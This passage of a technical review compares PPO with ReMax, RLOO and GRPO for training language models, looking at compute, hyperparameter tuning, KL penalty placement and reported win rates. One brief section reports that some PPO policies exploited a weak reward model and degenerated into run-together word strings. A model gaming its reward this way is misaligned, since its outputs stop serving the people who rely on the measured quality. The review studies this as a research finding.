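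The time saving is less certain. On four 80 GB GPUs, PPO ran out of memory unless Li and colleagues offloaded the optimizer states to the computer's main memory, which slows updates. ReMax could run with or without offloading.

| Method | Optimizer offloading | Largest batch | Generation per batch | Backpropagation per batch | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 112 | 4.7 s | 24.6 s | 2.9 h |
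| ReMax | Yes | 152 | 10.4 s | 14.0 s | 2.0 h |
| ReMax | No | 96 | 9.2 s | 4.0 s | 1.8 h |

In the headline comparison, PPO takes 2.9 hours and ReMax takes 1.8, a ratio of 1.6. Offloading explains most of this gap, even though the ratio is still about 1.5 when both methods use it. For each batch, PPO generates one set of responses and updates two networks, while ReMax generates two sets (sampled and greedy) and updates one network. ReMax is therefore faster only if updating a network takes longer than generating a set of responses, and offloading makes updates slow.

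Without offloading, ReMax needed 9.2 seconds to generate two sets of 96 responses and 4.0 seconds to update the policy, a total of 13.2 seconds. If PPO had enough memory to avoid offloading, it would need about 4.6 seconds to generate one set and 8.0 seconds for two updates, a total of 12.6 seconds, so by this estimate ReMax has no speed advantage. With the slower updates in the December 2023 version, at 10.9 seconds each, PPO would have taken about 1.3 times as long as ReMax. A team with four GPUs still gets the full saving, but one with more memory would mainly save on hardware.

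Generating the greedy response takes more compute as responses get longer. Li and colleagues partly solved this by stopping it at 128 tokens, half the usual limit, and scoring the unfinished text. This cut the run to 1.4 hours with similar rewards, although a limit of 64 tokens clearly hurt results. The method needs a reward model that can score an unfinished answer, so it would fail on automatically checked maths problems, where an unfinished solution usually has no final answer to check.

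PPO's settings also affect its speed. In the GPT-2 experiment, ReMax was 2.2 times as fast as PPO. Li and colleagues attribute the speed-up to PPO making four passes over each batch, compared with one in the Llama run.

### Tuning cost as a reason to prefer ReMax

Li and colleagues also applied ReMax to a stronger model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model. This part of the paper includes no PPO run. They acknowledge that PPO might perform as well, but say it would take more tuning than their resources allowed.

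This excuse is believable for Mistral, where a single ReMax run took 9.5 hours and the experiments used only one seed. It is less convincing for Llama-2-7B. Based on the paper's timings, trying three values of λ, the same number tried for DPO's β, would have taken about nine hours on the same four GPUs.

The admission can also be used to argue for ReMax. If PPO needs a long search to match a method that works right away, the time and compute for that search should count as part of what PPO requires. A university group that trains one model on four GPUs cares more about the result after two or three attempts than about the best result anyone could get. For that group, a comparison with an untuned PPO baseline may be closer to real use than one with a heavily tuned baseline. Li and colleagues suggest something similar in the December 2023 version, where they say ReMax may have done better because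 it has fewer settings to tune.

The argument is reasonable, but their experiments don't test it, because one PPO configuration can't show how hard PPO is to tune. A test would give both methods the same number of runs, vary the settings, and compare the typical and best results, much as Andrychowicz and colleagues did for the choices within their robot experiments. In the README, Li and colleagues support the heading "Easy to Tune" with AlpacaEval win rates, which measure the quality of the final responses, not the work needed to get them.

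ReMax wasn't free of tuning either. After the KL ablation, Li and colleagues conclude that choosing β to suit the task is key. For Mistral, they halved the learning rate, clipped the rewards, lowered the sampling temperature and switched to the full-step penalty. They describe the first three changes as ways to stabilize training, and say that tuning the values, which they did not do, could improve the results. ReMax probably needs less tuning than PPO, since it has no λ and no value model to train.

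The simpler method's advantage matters less if PPO settings carry over from one project to the next, because one team can run the search and publish the values for others to use. But if a good λ depends on response length and value model quality, as the arithmetic of GAE implies, each new task may need its own search, and the simpler method keeps its advantage.

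## RLOO: a PPO comparison with a small learning-rate search

In February 2024, four months after ReMax appeared, Ahmadian and colleagues made the stronger claim that PPO "is not the right tool for doing RL in RLHF". They reported that RLOO with four responses per prompt beat PPO's win rate by 10 to 32 percentage points. They also did more work on the PPO baseline than Li and colleagues reported for ReMax, searching over its learning rate, varying λ and switching off clipping. Based on these extra experiments, a large part of the gap seems to come from PPO's settings. In the experiment with the 32-point gap, PPO scored 20 points below another method that also trains a value model.

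### The argument from a strong starting model

Bootstrapping and clipping both guard against noisy or oversized updates, which are a danger for a robot policy that starts from random weights. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this danger is much smaller for a pretrained and instruction-tuned language model. In their tuned Llama model, the most probable token gets about 60% of the probability at each position after the first, and the top 16 tokens get over 90%, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. Because so few tokens are likely, they expect the gradient to be steady enough that reducing its noise isn't worth the added bias.

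Concentrated probabilities don't guarantee a steady gradient, though, because the noise also depends on how much the rewards differ between responses. Li and colleagues found that REINFORCE failed to improve the reward at all when they subtracted no baseline from it. In Ahmadian's own experiments, RLOO, which estimates the expected reward separately for each prompt, beat REINFORCE with a single running average for all prompts. RLOO also used more samples, but both differences make the gradient less noisy, so reducing noise probably still helps. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that reducing noise by relying on the value model's predictions does more harm than good.

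They also argue that the algorithm should treat the whole response as one action, since only the finished response receives a real reward. Because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, this just gives every token the same advantage. A token-by-token method with λ = 1 and γ = 1 differs in only two ways. It can subtract a different reference reward at each position, and each token's advantage includes only the KL penalties from that position onwards. The whole-response method also includes penalties on earlier tokens, which adds noise but no bias because the token can't have influenced them.

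### How they set up the runs

The experiments cover two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and replying to a user in a conversation (Anthropic-HH). The HH data is the same data that Li and colleagues used for ReMax. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on both tasks and Llama-7B on HH only. GPT-4 compared the models' responses to 1,000 test prompts with human-written summaries for TL;DR and with the responses that people had preferred for HH.

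Besides PPO and RLOO, they ran two simpler methods that help to locate the source of the gap:

- Vanilla PG (for "policy gradient") keeps the value model but sets λ to 1 and drops clipping and the probability ratio. The value model learns from observed rewards, without bootstrapping.
- REINFORCE with a running average has no value model. It subtracts the average of all rewards seen so far in training.

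Ahmadian and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.000001 and 0.00001 for PPO and Vanilla PG. They also tried 0.00002 for RLOO and for RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on the best of several sampled responses. All runs ended up using 0.000001, so the extra value gave RLOO no advantage. Since 0.000001 was the lowest rate tried, the best rate for PPO or RLOO could be lower. It could also lie between 0.000001 and 0.00001, a tenfold range in which they tested no other values.

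The other shared settings also look fair. Every method took two gradient steps per batch, and β was 0.03 for TL;DR and 0.1 for HH. PPO and RLOO both included the KL penalty in the reward, so they had the same objective, whereas it is unclear whether PPO and ReMax did.

Most PPO-specific settings are missing. The preprint gives γ = 1 for PPO, but not λ, ε, the value model's starting weights or a separate learning rate for it. The ACL conference version has the same gaps. It says that the policy and the reward model both started from the instruction-tuned model, but doesn't mention the value model. The only code it links to is the RLOO trainer in TRL, which Hugging Face built on its own PPO code, so the trainer doesn't show how the paper's PPO baseline was run.

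### Varying λ and removing clipping

In the ablations with Llama on HH, Ahmadian and colleagues ran PPO with λ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, and the training reward fell steadily as λ fell. This is expected under GAE when the value model is inaccurate, because lowering λ reduces the weight of the final reward for early tokens. RLOO's responses reached about 60 tokens on this task. For the first token of a response that long, the final reward has a weight of 5% at λ = 0.95 and practically zero at λ = 0.5.

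With λ at 1, the RLOO paper removed clipping from both the policy and the value model, then removed the probability ratio as well. Neither change hurt the reward, and removing clipping may have helped slightly. Across all models and datasets, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average. Because the ratio should be exactly 1 on the first of the two gradient steps, the share on the second step could be up to twice the average, which is still small.

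The ablations support Ahmadian's case against PPO's extra components. Clipping, which gives PPO its name and is its main difference from older methods, had no useful effect in these runs. However, the plots show only training reward, not win rates, and cover about 80 steps with one model on one dataset. The clipping result is also weak evidence about PPO with many gradient steps per batch or a high learning rate.

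The λ ablation also casts doubt on the paper's PPO baseline. As the paper notes, PPO with λ = 1 and without clipping or the probability ratio becomes Vanilla PG. If clipping makes no difference and the PPO baseline had used λ = 1, the two methods should have had about the same win rate on HH with Llama, but PPO scored 32.0% and Vanilla PG scored 52.3%. The PPO baseline therefore most likely used a lower λ, perhaps the usual 0.95, even though the ablation on the same model and data had favoured λ = 1. The other likely explanation is that this particular PPO run went wrong.

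The value model may also have had too little time to learn. Ahmadian and colleagues turned value clipping off for the clipping ablation, which implies that it was on in the ordinary PPO runs. The Llama runs lasted only about 100 batches, and test rewards ranged from about 2 to 7. With the common clip width of 0.2, a value model that started near 0 would need about 20 batches, a fifth of the run, to reach an average reward of 4. Initializing the value model from the reward model might make this delay much shorter.

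### Splitting the win-rate gap

The table gives the final win rates, in percent.

| Method | Value model | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla PG | Yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, running average | No | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | No | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | No | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

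One can get from PPO to RLOO with four responses in three steps, and the total gap is the sum of the three differences.

| Change | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO to Vanilla PG: new settings, same kind of value model | 2.8 | 7.2 | 20.3 |
| Vanilla PG to REINFORCE: value model removed | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| REINFORCE to RLOO: four responses per prompt, compared with each other | 7.2 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
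| Total | 10.3 | 14.5 | 32.1 |

Changes that keep a value model account for 27% of the gap between PPO and RLOO on TL;DR, 50% on HH with Pythia and 63% on HH with Llama, where PPO trails by the most. Replacing the value model with a running average adds between 0.3 and 3.0 points, and the rest of the gap comes from RLOO's use of several responses per prompt. The split depends somewhat on the order of these steps. For example, a better λ might matter less with more samples. But no run combines a value model with several responses per prompt, so the results allow only this order.

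Some of these differences could be due to chance. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of a difference between two win rates is about 2 points if the two results are independent, and probably less here because all models answered the same prompts. The gaps of 7.2 and 20.3 points between PPO and Vanilla PG on HH are too large to be explained by which prompts were sampled, but the 2.8-point gap on TL;DR and the gains from removing the value model could be. (In their introduction, Ahmadian and colleagues put Vanilla PG's smallest lead over PPO at 3.2 points, but their win rates give 2.8.) They don't report repeating the runs with different random seeds, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

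Even so, the middle step is good evidence for the critic-free methods. A running average is a very crude estimate of the expected reward because it ignores the prompt, while a value model uses the prompt and every token written so far. If the value model can't beat a running average even at λ = 1, where its errors cause no bias, it doesn't justify its extra compute and memory in these runs. Training the value model better might change that, but those who want to keep it should have to show this.

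### Unequal samples per prompt

RLOO also trained on more text than PPO did. Ahmadian and colleagues plot RLOO's test reward against the number of responses sampled, measured in batches. On TL;DR, that axis runs to about 2,500 for 600 training steps, or about four batches per step. RLOO with four responses per prompt must therefore have sampled four responses for every prompt in the batch, rather than using a quarter of the prompts to keep the number of responses the same.

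The RLOO paper doesn't state how many samples per prompt PPO used. It was probably one, because the paper lists PPO with the methods that have no group size and describes REINFORCE with a running average as working well "even without using multiple samples during RLHF". The paper matches sampling budgets between RLOO and RAFT, but not between RLOO and PPO.

RLOO's extra responses add computation. If PPO samples one response per prompt and its value model is as large as the policy, it generates one response for each prompt and updates two networks on it. RLOO with two responses generates twice as much and does about the same amount of updating. With four responses, it generates four times as much and does twice as much updating. RLOO uses less memory than PPO in both cases, but with four responses it should use more computation per prompt.

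RLOO with two responses is therefore the fairer comparison, and it still beats Vanilla PG by 3.8 points on TL;DR, 11.2 on HH with Pythia and 9.9 on HH with Llama. The number of responses alone can't explain all the results, since going from two to four raised the win rate on TL;DR and on HH with Llama but lowered it by 3.9 points on HH with Pythia. To separate the effects, one would have to give Vanilla PG two responses per prompt as well. Both PPO and Vanilla PG allow this, because the value model can score any number of responses to the same prompt.

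### PPO's sixteen-token answers

On HH with Llama, PPO had a win rate of 32.0%, and its responses averaged only 16.5 tokens. Vanilla PG averaged 39.1 tokens, REINFORCE with a running average 47.2, and RLOO about 60. DPO, which uses no reward model and which Li and colleagues also tested, averaged 104.4.

In one example from Ahmadian and colleagues, the models are asked why it hurts to stretch too hard. The PPO model answers in one sentence: "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." The RLOO model with four responses per prompt starts with the same sentence, then explains the cause and advises stretching gradually. GPT-4 was instructed to pick the more helpful response for this task, so a correct answer that stops after one sentence will usually lose.

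PPO seems to have settled on a policy that was poor even by its own objective. The reward model probably didn't cause the short answers, because all of the reinforcement learning methods trained against the same one, and those that produced longer answers also earned higher rewards. A biased value model can shorten responses in this way, and so can a λ below 1, which weakens the final reward for early tokens but not their own KL penalty.

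PPO's results on the other tasks also suggest a failed run. PPO was one point ahead of DPO on TL;DR but 30 points behind on HH with Llama. The printed PPO summary from TL;DR has an ordinary length. Ahmadian and colleagues remark on the short HH answers but don't treat them as a fault in the run or report any attempt to fix them.

The RLOO researchers could reply that this is the problem with PPO, since a competent team gave PPO and RLOO about the same small search and only PPO collapsed. As with ReMax, that matters to a team that can't run a long search, and it fits their complaint that PPO takes "niche expertise" to tune. But the result doesn't show how well PPO can do. The change to Vanilla PG more than doubled answer length and raised the win rate by 20 points, and their own λ ablation had already suggested that change. They also didn't measure PPO's sensitivity directly, because they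 tested robustness to different KL weights and reward noise only for RLOO and RAFT.

### A PPO reproduction on the same task

PPO can do well on TL;DR with a model of the same family and size as the one in the RLOO paper. A month after the RLOO preprint, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's earlier work on this task with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). They had a reason to make PPO work because they weren't proposing a rival to it, and they published every setting.

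| Setting | PPO baseline for RLOO, on TL;DR | PPO in the reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Not stated | 0.95 |
| Clipping range ε | Not stated | 0.2 |
| Value clipping | Apparently on, width not stated | 0.2 |
| Value initialization | Not stated | Reward model |
| Policy learning rate | 0.000001, constant after warm-up | 0.000003, falling linearly |
| KL weight β | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 2 | 4 |
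| Responses in total | At most about 307,000, if one per prompt | 1,000,000 |
| Random seeds | Not stated | 4 |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| Win rate against human summaries | 67.6% | Nearly 80% for the best 6.9B model |

Huang and colleagues didn't tune much either. They took most of their settings from OpenAI's work, which had involved separate searches for each training stage, and used one learning rate throughout without searching for it. But they trained for many more gradient steps. With batches of 512 and four gradient steps per batch, a million responses give about 7,800 steps, compared with at most 1,200 in the PPO baseline for RLOO. Their learning rate also started three times as high. A million responses is close to the 1.2 million that RLOO with four responses per prompt would have used in 600 batches of 512 prompts.

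The usual λ of 0.95 did no obvious harm here. Responses had at most 53 tokens, so even the first token of the longest response got 7% of its signal directly from the reward. The value model started as a copy of the reward model, which made its initial estimates for unfinished responses badly wrong. Huang and colleagues had trained the reward model to give a meaningful score only at the token that ends the response, and its output at other tokens was almost always negative. In one example, the output stays between about −7 and −2 for most of the response and then reaches 0.65 at the end. PPO had to correct the value model during training, which seems to have been possible with short responses and thousands of gradient steps.

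The reproduction also gives reasons not to trust single runs. At 1 billion parameters, two PPO runs drifted far from the starting model and reached higher total reward than the others, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The summaries had degenerated into long strings of words without spaces. The policy had learned to exploit a weak reward model. This could also happen with RLOO, and Ahmadian and colleagues list it among the problems they did not study.

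Huang and colleagues also found that a small code change, dividing the rewards in each minibatch by their standard deviation, made the summaries shorter and lowered their win rate. Against summaries of similar length, the win rate stayed about the same. Longer PPO summaries generally won more often, so a setting that mainly affects length can appear to affect quality. This is another reason for caution about PPO's 16.5-token answers.

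### How far the judge moves the numbers

The reproduction's "nearly 80%" and RLOO's 77.9% are not directly comparable because they came from different judges. Hugging Face later evaluated the reproduction's 1-billion-parameter starting model with both judges. GPT-3.5 preferred the model's summaries to the human ones 34.4% of the time, according to Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* documentation. GPT-4 preferred them 21.3% of the time, according to *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), the Hugging Face blog post that announced the trainer. After RLOO training, the 1B model's figures were 53.2% with GPT-3.5 and 40.1% with GPT-4. GPT-4's figures were about 13 points lower in both cases.

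If the same correction applied to the best 6.9B model, its win rate under GPT-4 would be in the high 60s, almost the same as that of Ahmadian's PPO baseline. That would suggest their TL;DR baseline was sound and RLOO's lead over it was real. But a correction measured on a weak model may not hold for a stronger one. The blog post reports a GPT-4 win rate of 78.7% for a 6.9B model trained with RLOO and describes RLOO as competitive with PPO, which would be an odd way to describe a ten-point lead.

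The reward models, the test prompts and the instructions to the judge may also have differed between the two papers, and the reproduction's win rate comes from the best of several runs. We therefore can't tell from the two PPO win rates which team configured PPO better.

### PPO and RLOO in the same library

The comparison in TRL is more controlled because both methods share most of their code and start from the same instruction-tuned and reward models, released by Huang and colleagues. For the 1B model, Hugging Face's *PPOv2 Trainer* documentation reports a win rate of 52.8% for PPO's summaries, against 53.2% for RLOO's with the same judge.

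Both runs used a learning rate of 0.000003 and a million episodes, so their sampling budgets were equal if an episode means one response for RLOO, as it does for PPO. Some other settings differed. The RLOO command sets β to 0.03 and specifies two passes over two minibatches, while the PPO command leaves these at the library's defaults. RLOO also averaged four times as many responses into each gradient step on the same number of GPUs. Both configurations look reasonable, but neither page describes a search for the best one.

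The documented commands differ more at 6.9 billion parameters, where the RLOO command sets a million episodes and the PPO command sets 100,000. The lower figure may be a typo, since the 1B PPO command sets a million, and both pages describe the 6.9B experiments as unfinished. But the blog post refers readers to the documentation for its commands, so anyone who used them to reproduce the 6.9B comparison would train PPO for a tenth as many episodes as RLOO.

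RLOO had its own disadvantage in TRL. The trainer treats the response as one action, so it computes and clips a single probability ratio for the whole response. Hugging Face found that 16-bit rounding makes token probabilities differ slightly between generation and training, even before any update. These errors can build up over a response. Clipping removed the gradient for about 3% of the data under PPO, but for 20 to 40% under RLOO. The share for RLOO barely changed with more gradient steps per batch, which suggests that the clipping was caused by rounding rather than by changes in the policy.

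The worked example in the post exaggerates the effect because it sums ten tokens on one side of a ratio and nine on the other, which gives a ratio of about 12. With the same nine tokens on both sides, the ratio is about 0.98. Whatever the exact cause, RLOO probably wasted a good part of its data and still matched PPO at 1B, so a corrected version might do better.

Hugging Face reports that RLOO in TRL used 50 to 70% less GPU memory than PPO, and ran twice as fast at 1B and up to three times as fast at 6.9B. Even with a tie in win rate, these savings are a good argument for RLOO, but they don't show that PPO gives worse results.

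The TRL runs also help show how large a gap must be to mean much. With Pythia-6.9B, two responses per prompt and GPT-4 as the judge, RLOO reached 74.2% on TL;DR in Ahmadian's experiments and 78.7% in TRL. Changing the reward model, learning rate and code base raised the same algorithm's score by 4.5 points, more than the 2.8 points between PPO and Vanilla PG on that task.

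## GRPO: DeepSeek's test of PPO at two settings of λ

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024, the same month as the RLOO preprint, but they didn't train a PPO model to compare it with. DeepSeek later used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In 2025 the R1 team published a comparison of GRPO with PPO at two values of λ. PPO did much worse than GRPO at the common value of 0.95, but nearly as well at 1.

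### What DeepSeekMath compared

The main experiment applied GRPO to DeepSeekMath-Instruct 7B, a model already fine-tuned on worked maths solutions. Accuracy on MATH rose from 46.8% to 51.7%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, rose from 82.9% to 88.2%. To compare algorithms, Shao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model in four ways:

- Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT): sample answers from the starting model, keep the correct ones and train on them.
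- Online RFT: do the same, but sample from the current policy.
- GRPO with outcome supervision: a reward model scores each finished response.
- GRPO with process supervision: a reward model scores each step of the response.

Each method did better than the one before it. PPO appears in the paper only in formulas and in a table that classifies training methods.

GRPO's lead over Online RFT doesn't suggest a lead over PPO. Online RFT gives every correct answer a weight of 1 and every wrong answer a weight of 0, so it never lowers the probability of a wrong answer. GRPO does, and Shao and colleagues credit its lead partly to this. PPO also lowers the probability of responses that do worse than expected, and it can use the same reward model as GRPO.

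The paper also lists scores for two 7B models that earlier projects had trained with PPO, Math-Shepherd-Mistral (which Shao and some of the same colleagues had helped develop) and WizardMath-v1.1. Both reached 33.0% on MATH, compared with 51.7% for the GRPO model. But DeepSeekMath-Instruct was already 13.8 points ahead of them before any reinforcement learning, so these scores are almost useless for comparing the algorithms.

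The result for process supervision complicates the case against a value model. With process supervision, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for its own step and all later steps. If a solution has three steps with normalized rewards of 1, 0.5 and −1, the tokens in the first step get an advantage of 0.5, those in the second −0.5 and those in the third −1. Shao and colleagues conclude that such step-by-step credit is beneficial, and PPO's value model is supposed to supply the same kind of credit. Its task is harder, though, because it has to learn from final rewards which steps were good, while the process reward model has already learned to score steps.

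### The reasons for dropping the value model

Shao and colleagues give three reasons for replacing the value model with a group average. The first is that a value model takes memory and computation. They don't report measurements, but the memory saving should be close to the one Li and colleagues calculated for ReMax.

GRPO covers fewer questions than PPO can with the same number of responses, because it needs several responses to each question. The main run used 64. If the batch size of 1,024 counts responses, each batch covered only 16 questions, while PPO could have covered 1,024. The paper doesn't test whether the more accurate reference reward makes up for the loss of variety.

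Their second reason is that the reward model usually scores only the last token, which "may complicate" training a value model that is accurate at every token. This is plausible, and Kazemnejad and colleagues later found inaccurate value predictions on maths problems. But it is a conjecture in DeepSeekMath, since Shao and colleagues didn't train a value model.

The third reason is that developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers to the same question, so scores for different questions may not share a common scale. Subtracting the group average removes any offset specific to the question. This is a good argument against subtracting one running average for all questions, but a weaker one against a value model, which takes the question as input and can learn the offset. The argument may also matter less for DeepSeekMath, because its reward model's training data came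 from automatic judgments of whether answers were correct.

The first case for GRPO over PPO therefore rested on GRPO's lower memory use and on argument. Neither depends on PPO's configuration, so the memory saving in particular is hard to dispute. But the paper contains no evidence that GRPO trains a model at least as good as PPO's.

### PPO at λ = 0.95 and λ = 1

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, describes how R1 was trained. The PPO comparison is in its supplementary information and in an appendix to the revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Peer review may have prompted the comparison, since DeepSeek clarified technical details in response to reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

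Guo and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO on the MATH task using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.4 billion for each token. They plot the results and write that PPO performs "considerably worse than GRPO" with λ at 0.95, which they call the default in most open-source implementations. With λ at 1, PPO's performance "improves substantially, nearing that of GRPO".

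DeepSeek's test is unusually direct evidence that a ranking of algorithms depends on a PPO setting. It is more credible because DeepSeek developed GRPO and had little to gain from showing that PPO could almost match it. The effect is in the direction expected from the GAE formula when rewards arrive at the end, and it agrees with the λ experiments in Ahmadian et al. and Kazemnejad et al.

The description leaves out most other settings:

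| Setting | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.95 and 1 | Not used |
| Value initialization | Not stated | Not used |
| Value warm-up | Not stated | Not used |
| Learning rates | Not stated | Not stated |
| Clipping range ε | Not stated | Not stated |
| KL penalty | Presumably in the reward, weight not stated | Presumably in the loss, weight not stated |
| Responses per question | Not stated | Not stated |
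| Random seeds | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tuning | λ, possibly other settings | None described |

Without the number of seeds, we can't tell whether GRPO's remaining lead at λ = 1 is more than chance. The best λ could also lie between the two tested values, for example at 0.99, and PPO might have improved further with a better value learning rate or a warm-up.

The result at λ = 0.95 suggests that the value model was inaccurate, since a lower λ should not hurt performance when the model's predictions are accurate. The comparison therefore shows that PPO needs a high λ when its value model is inaccurate, but it doesn't show how PPO would perform with an accurate one.

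At λ = 1, PPO and GRPO differ mainly in whether the subtracted reference reward comes from the value model or from the group. If the two estimates are about equally useful, the methods should perform about equally well, as they nearly did. That is a good reason to prefer GRPO for someone who has to pay for the value model, since this second network brought no visible gain over an average. The λ = 0.95 run seems to offer a different reason, that PPO trains a much worse model.

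In this comparison, the choice of λ accounted for most of the gap between PPO and GRPO on one model and one task. GRPO still did slightly better, so the result doesn't support the claim that PPO is better.

### Where the KL penalty goes

Guo and colleagues also note that PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it to the loss. They argue that PPO's approach may penalize long responses and keep the policy from learning to write longer ones.

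For a response of T tokens, PPO's total reward is

R − β · Σₜ log( policy probability of token t / reference probability of token t )

A term in the sum is negative when the policy assigns a token a lower probability than the reference model does. But the policy mostly samples tokens to which it assigns a high probability, so the terms are positive on average once the two models differ, and each extra token tends to increase the sum.

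Suppose β is 0.01, the average log-ratio is 0.05 per token, and the reward for a correct answer is 1. A 500-token solution then has a total penalty of 0.25, and a 2,000-token solution has a penalty of 1.0, which cancels the reward. The extra 1,500 tokens make up for their added penalty only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by at least 75 percentage points.

A value model doesn't remove this pressure. It can predict future penalties, so the expected ones don't lower a token's advantage. But a token that starts a long check of earlier work brings more penalties than predicted, which does lower its advantage.

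The effect of the penalty also depends on λ. The direct effect of a later penalty fades over about 20 tokens at λ = 0.95, but every later penalty counts in full at λ = 1. Raising λ to 1 in DeepSeek's test would therefore have restored the final reward's direct effect on early tokens, but also exposed those tokens to the penalties of the whole response. If PPO's penalty was in the reward, this added exposure may explain part of the gap that remained.

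GRPO's version works differently. In the formula that Shao and colleagues give, the penalty for a token is

u − log u − 1, where u = reference probability / policy probability

and GRPO averages it over the tokens of the response. At the same average departure per token, a response of 2,000 tokens therefore has the same penalty as one of 500. Differentiating the formula shows that the penalty adds β(u − 1) to the token's own advantage and nothing to the advantages of earlier tokens, at least when the policy takes one step per batch.

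If the policy makes a token 100 times as likely as the reference model does, PPO penalizes the token by 4.6β, because the natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6. With λ = 1, the penalty also counts against every earlier token. GRPO lowers only that token's advantage, by 0.99β, and the reduction never exceeds β however far the token's probability rises. In DeepSeekMath, β was 0.04, while advantages are typically around 1.

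The two versions also discourage different changes to the policy. Averaged over the policy's samples, GRPO's term has the gradient of the reverse divergence, measured from the reference model to the policy. That divergence lightly penalizes tokens that the policy has started to produce and heavily penalizes the loss of tokens that are likely under the reference model. Equal values of β in PPO and GRPO therefore don't mean equally strong penalties, and the ReMax comparison may have the same problem.

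This matters for models like R1 because their responses grow so long. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the first training run of this kind, which produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, limited responses to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later, with β at only 0.001. Even with β this small, including the penalty in the reward would subtract 0.5 for a 10,000-token response with an average log-ratio of 0.05, which is half the reward for a correct answer. The R1 team also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, which resets the penalty to zero each time.

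The length argument is sound, but it isn't an argument against the value model, because a team can move PPO's penalty into the loss, or drop it, and keep everything else. Ahmadian and colleagues put the penalty in the reward for RLOO, which has no value model. The placement is a convention of each method, and Guo and colleagues don't report a run that changes only the placement.

The DeepSeekMath version of GRPO also has a length effect of its own. It averages the loss over each response's tokens, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens lowers the probability of each token half as strongly as a wrong answer of 500. A difference in response length between PPO and GRPO could come from this averaging, from the KL penalty, or from both.

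### GRPO's own tuning

Guo and colleagues write that "Unlike GRPO, PPO requires additional hyperparameter tuning". It is true that GRPO has no λ. It avoids the problem because giving every token the full outcome of the response amounts to fixing λ at 1, the value that worked for PPO. But DeepSeek changed most of GRPO's other settings between the two projects:

| Setting | DeepSeekMath 7B | DeepSeek-R1, first stage |
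|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| KL weight β | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Responses per question | 64 | 16 |
| Maximum response length | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Gradient steps per round of sampling | 1 | 16 |
| Clipping range ε | No effect | 10 |

The models and tasks were very different, so the changes don't show that GRPO is sensitive to all of these settings. But *DeepSeek-R1* does say that the clipping range "plays a crucial role in training". A lower value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, and a higher one can make training unstable. The list of contributions credits Zhibin Gou with proposing the large value to improve GRPO.

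A clipping range of 10, 50 times the usual 0.2, allows the probability ratio to run from −9 to 11. A ratio can't be negative, so the lower limit never applies, and clipping acts only when a response scored above its group's average and the ratio exceeds 11. The remark about cutting off gradients for "a significant number of tokens" suggests that each token has its own ratio, although the R1 paper's formula uses one ratio for the whole response. Such a high limit would make more sense with a whole-response ratio, because small changes in thousands of tokens multiply.

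Either way, GRPO had an important setting that someone at DeepSeek had to find. If GRPO ran with a large ε in the MATH comparison and PPO with the customary 0.2, the clipping range would be another difference between them, unrelated to the value model. That difference would have no effect if both methods took one gradient step per batch.

### The case for GRPO at large scale

Guo and colleagues accept that PPO can perform comparably to GRPO when tuned. But they argue that GRPO is more practical for large models when resources are limited, because tuning PPO takes computation and its value model requires additional memory and computation.

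The stronger part of this reply is the point about the memory and compute that a value model needs, which no choice of λ reduces. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, has 671 billion parameters. In 16-bit precision, a value model of the same size would need about 1.3 terabytes for its weights alone, before gradients and optimizer states. DeepSeek's training software can include a value model, and it moves idle models out of GPU memory, but the value model would still need updating on every batch.

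The cost of tuning PPO is a less persuasive argument for λ than for other settings. The published comparison tried two values on a model with 2.4 billion active parameters, and the better one was the maximum, λ = 1, so another team can start there. The argument is stronger if settings that work for small models don't work for large ones. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses, and few organizations could afford to repeat such a run to try a second PPO setting. They would also have to choose the value model's learning rate and initialization.

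Guo and colleagues also argue that long reasoning makes the value model's task harder. A policy that reflects on its work may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, so the final reward is hard to predict from a partial response. A value model only has to predict the average reward, accounting for the chance that the policy will later correct a mistake. But if the policy corrects most of its mistakes, an early error hardly changes that average, and even a perfect value model would predict nearly the same reward for most of the response. It would then be little better as a baseline than the group average, which requires no extra network.

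This may be the best technical argument for GRPO in the R1 paper, and R1-Zero shows that the method can work at that scale. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But Guo and colleagues report no PPO run on the same model, and their MATH comparison used a much smaller one, so the claim that PPO would struggle with very long reasoning is untested in their paper.

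## REINFORCE++ and the conflicting rankings of PPO

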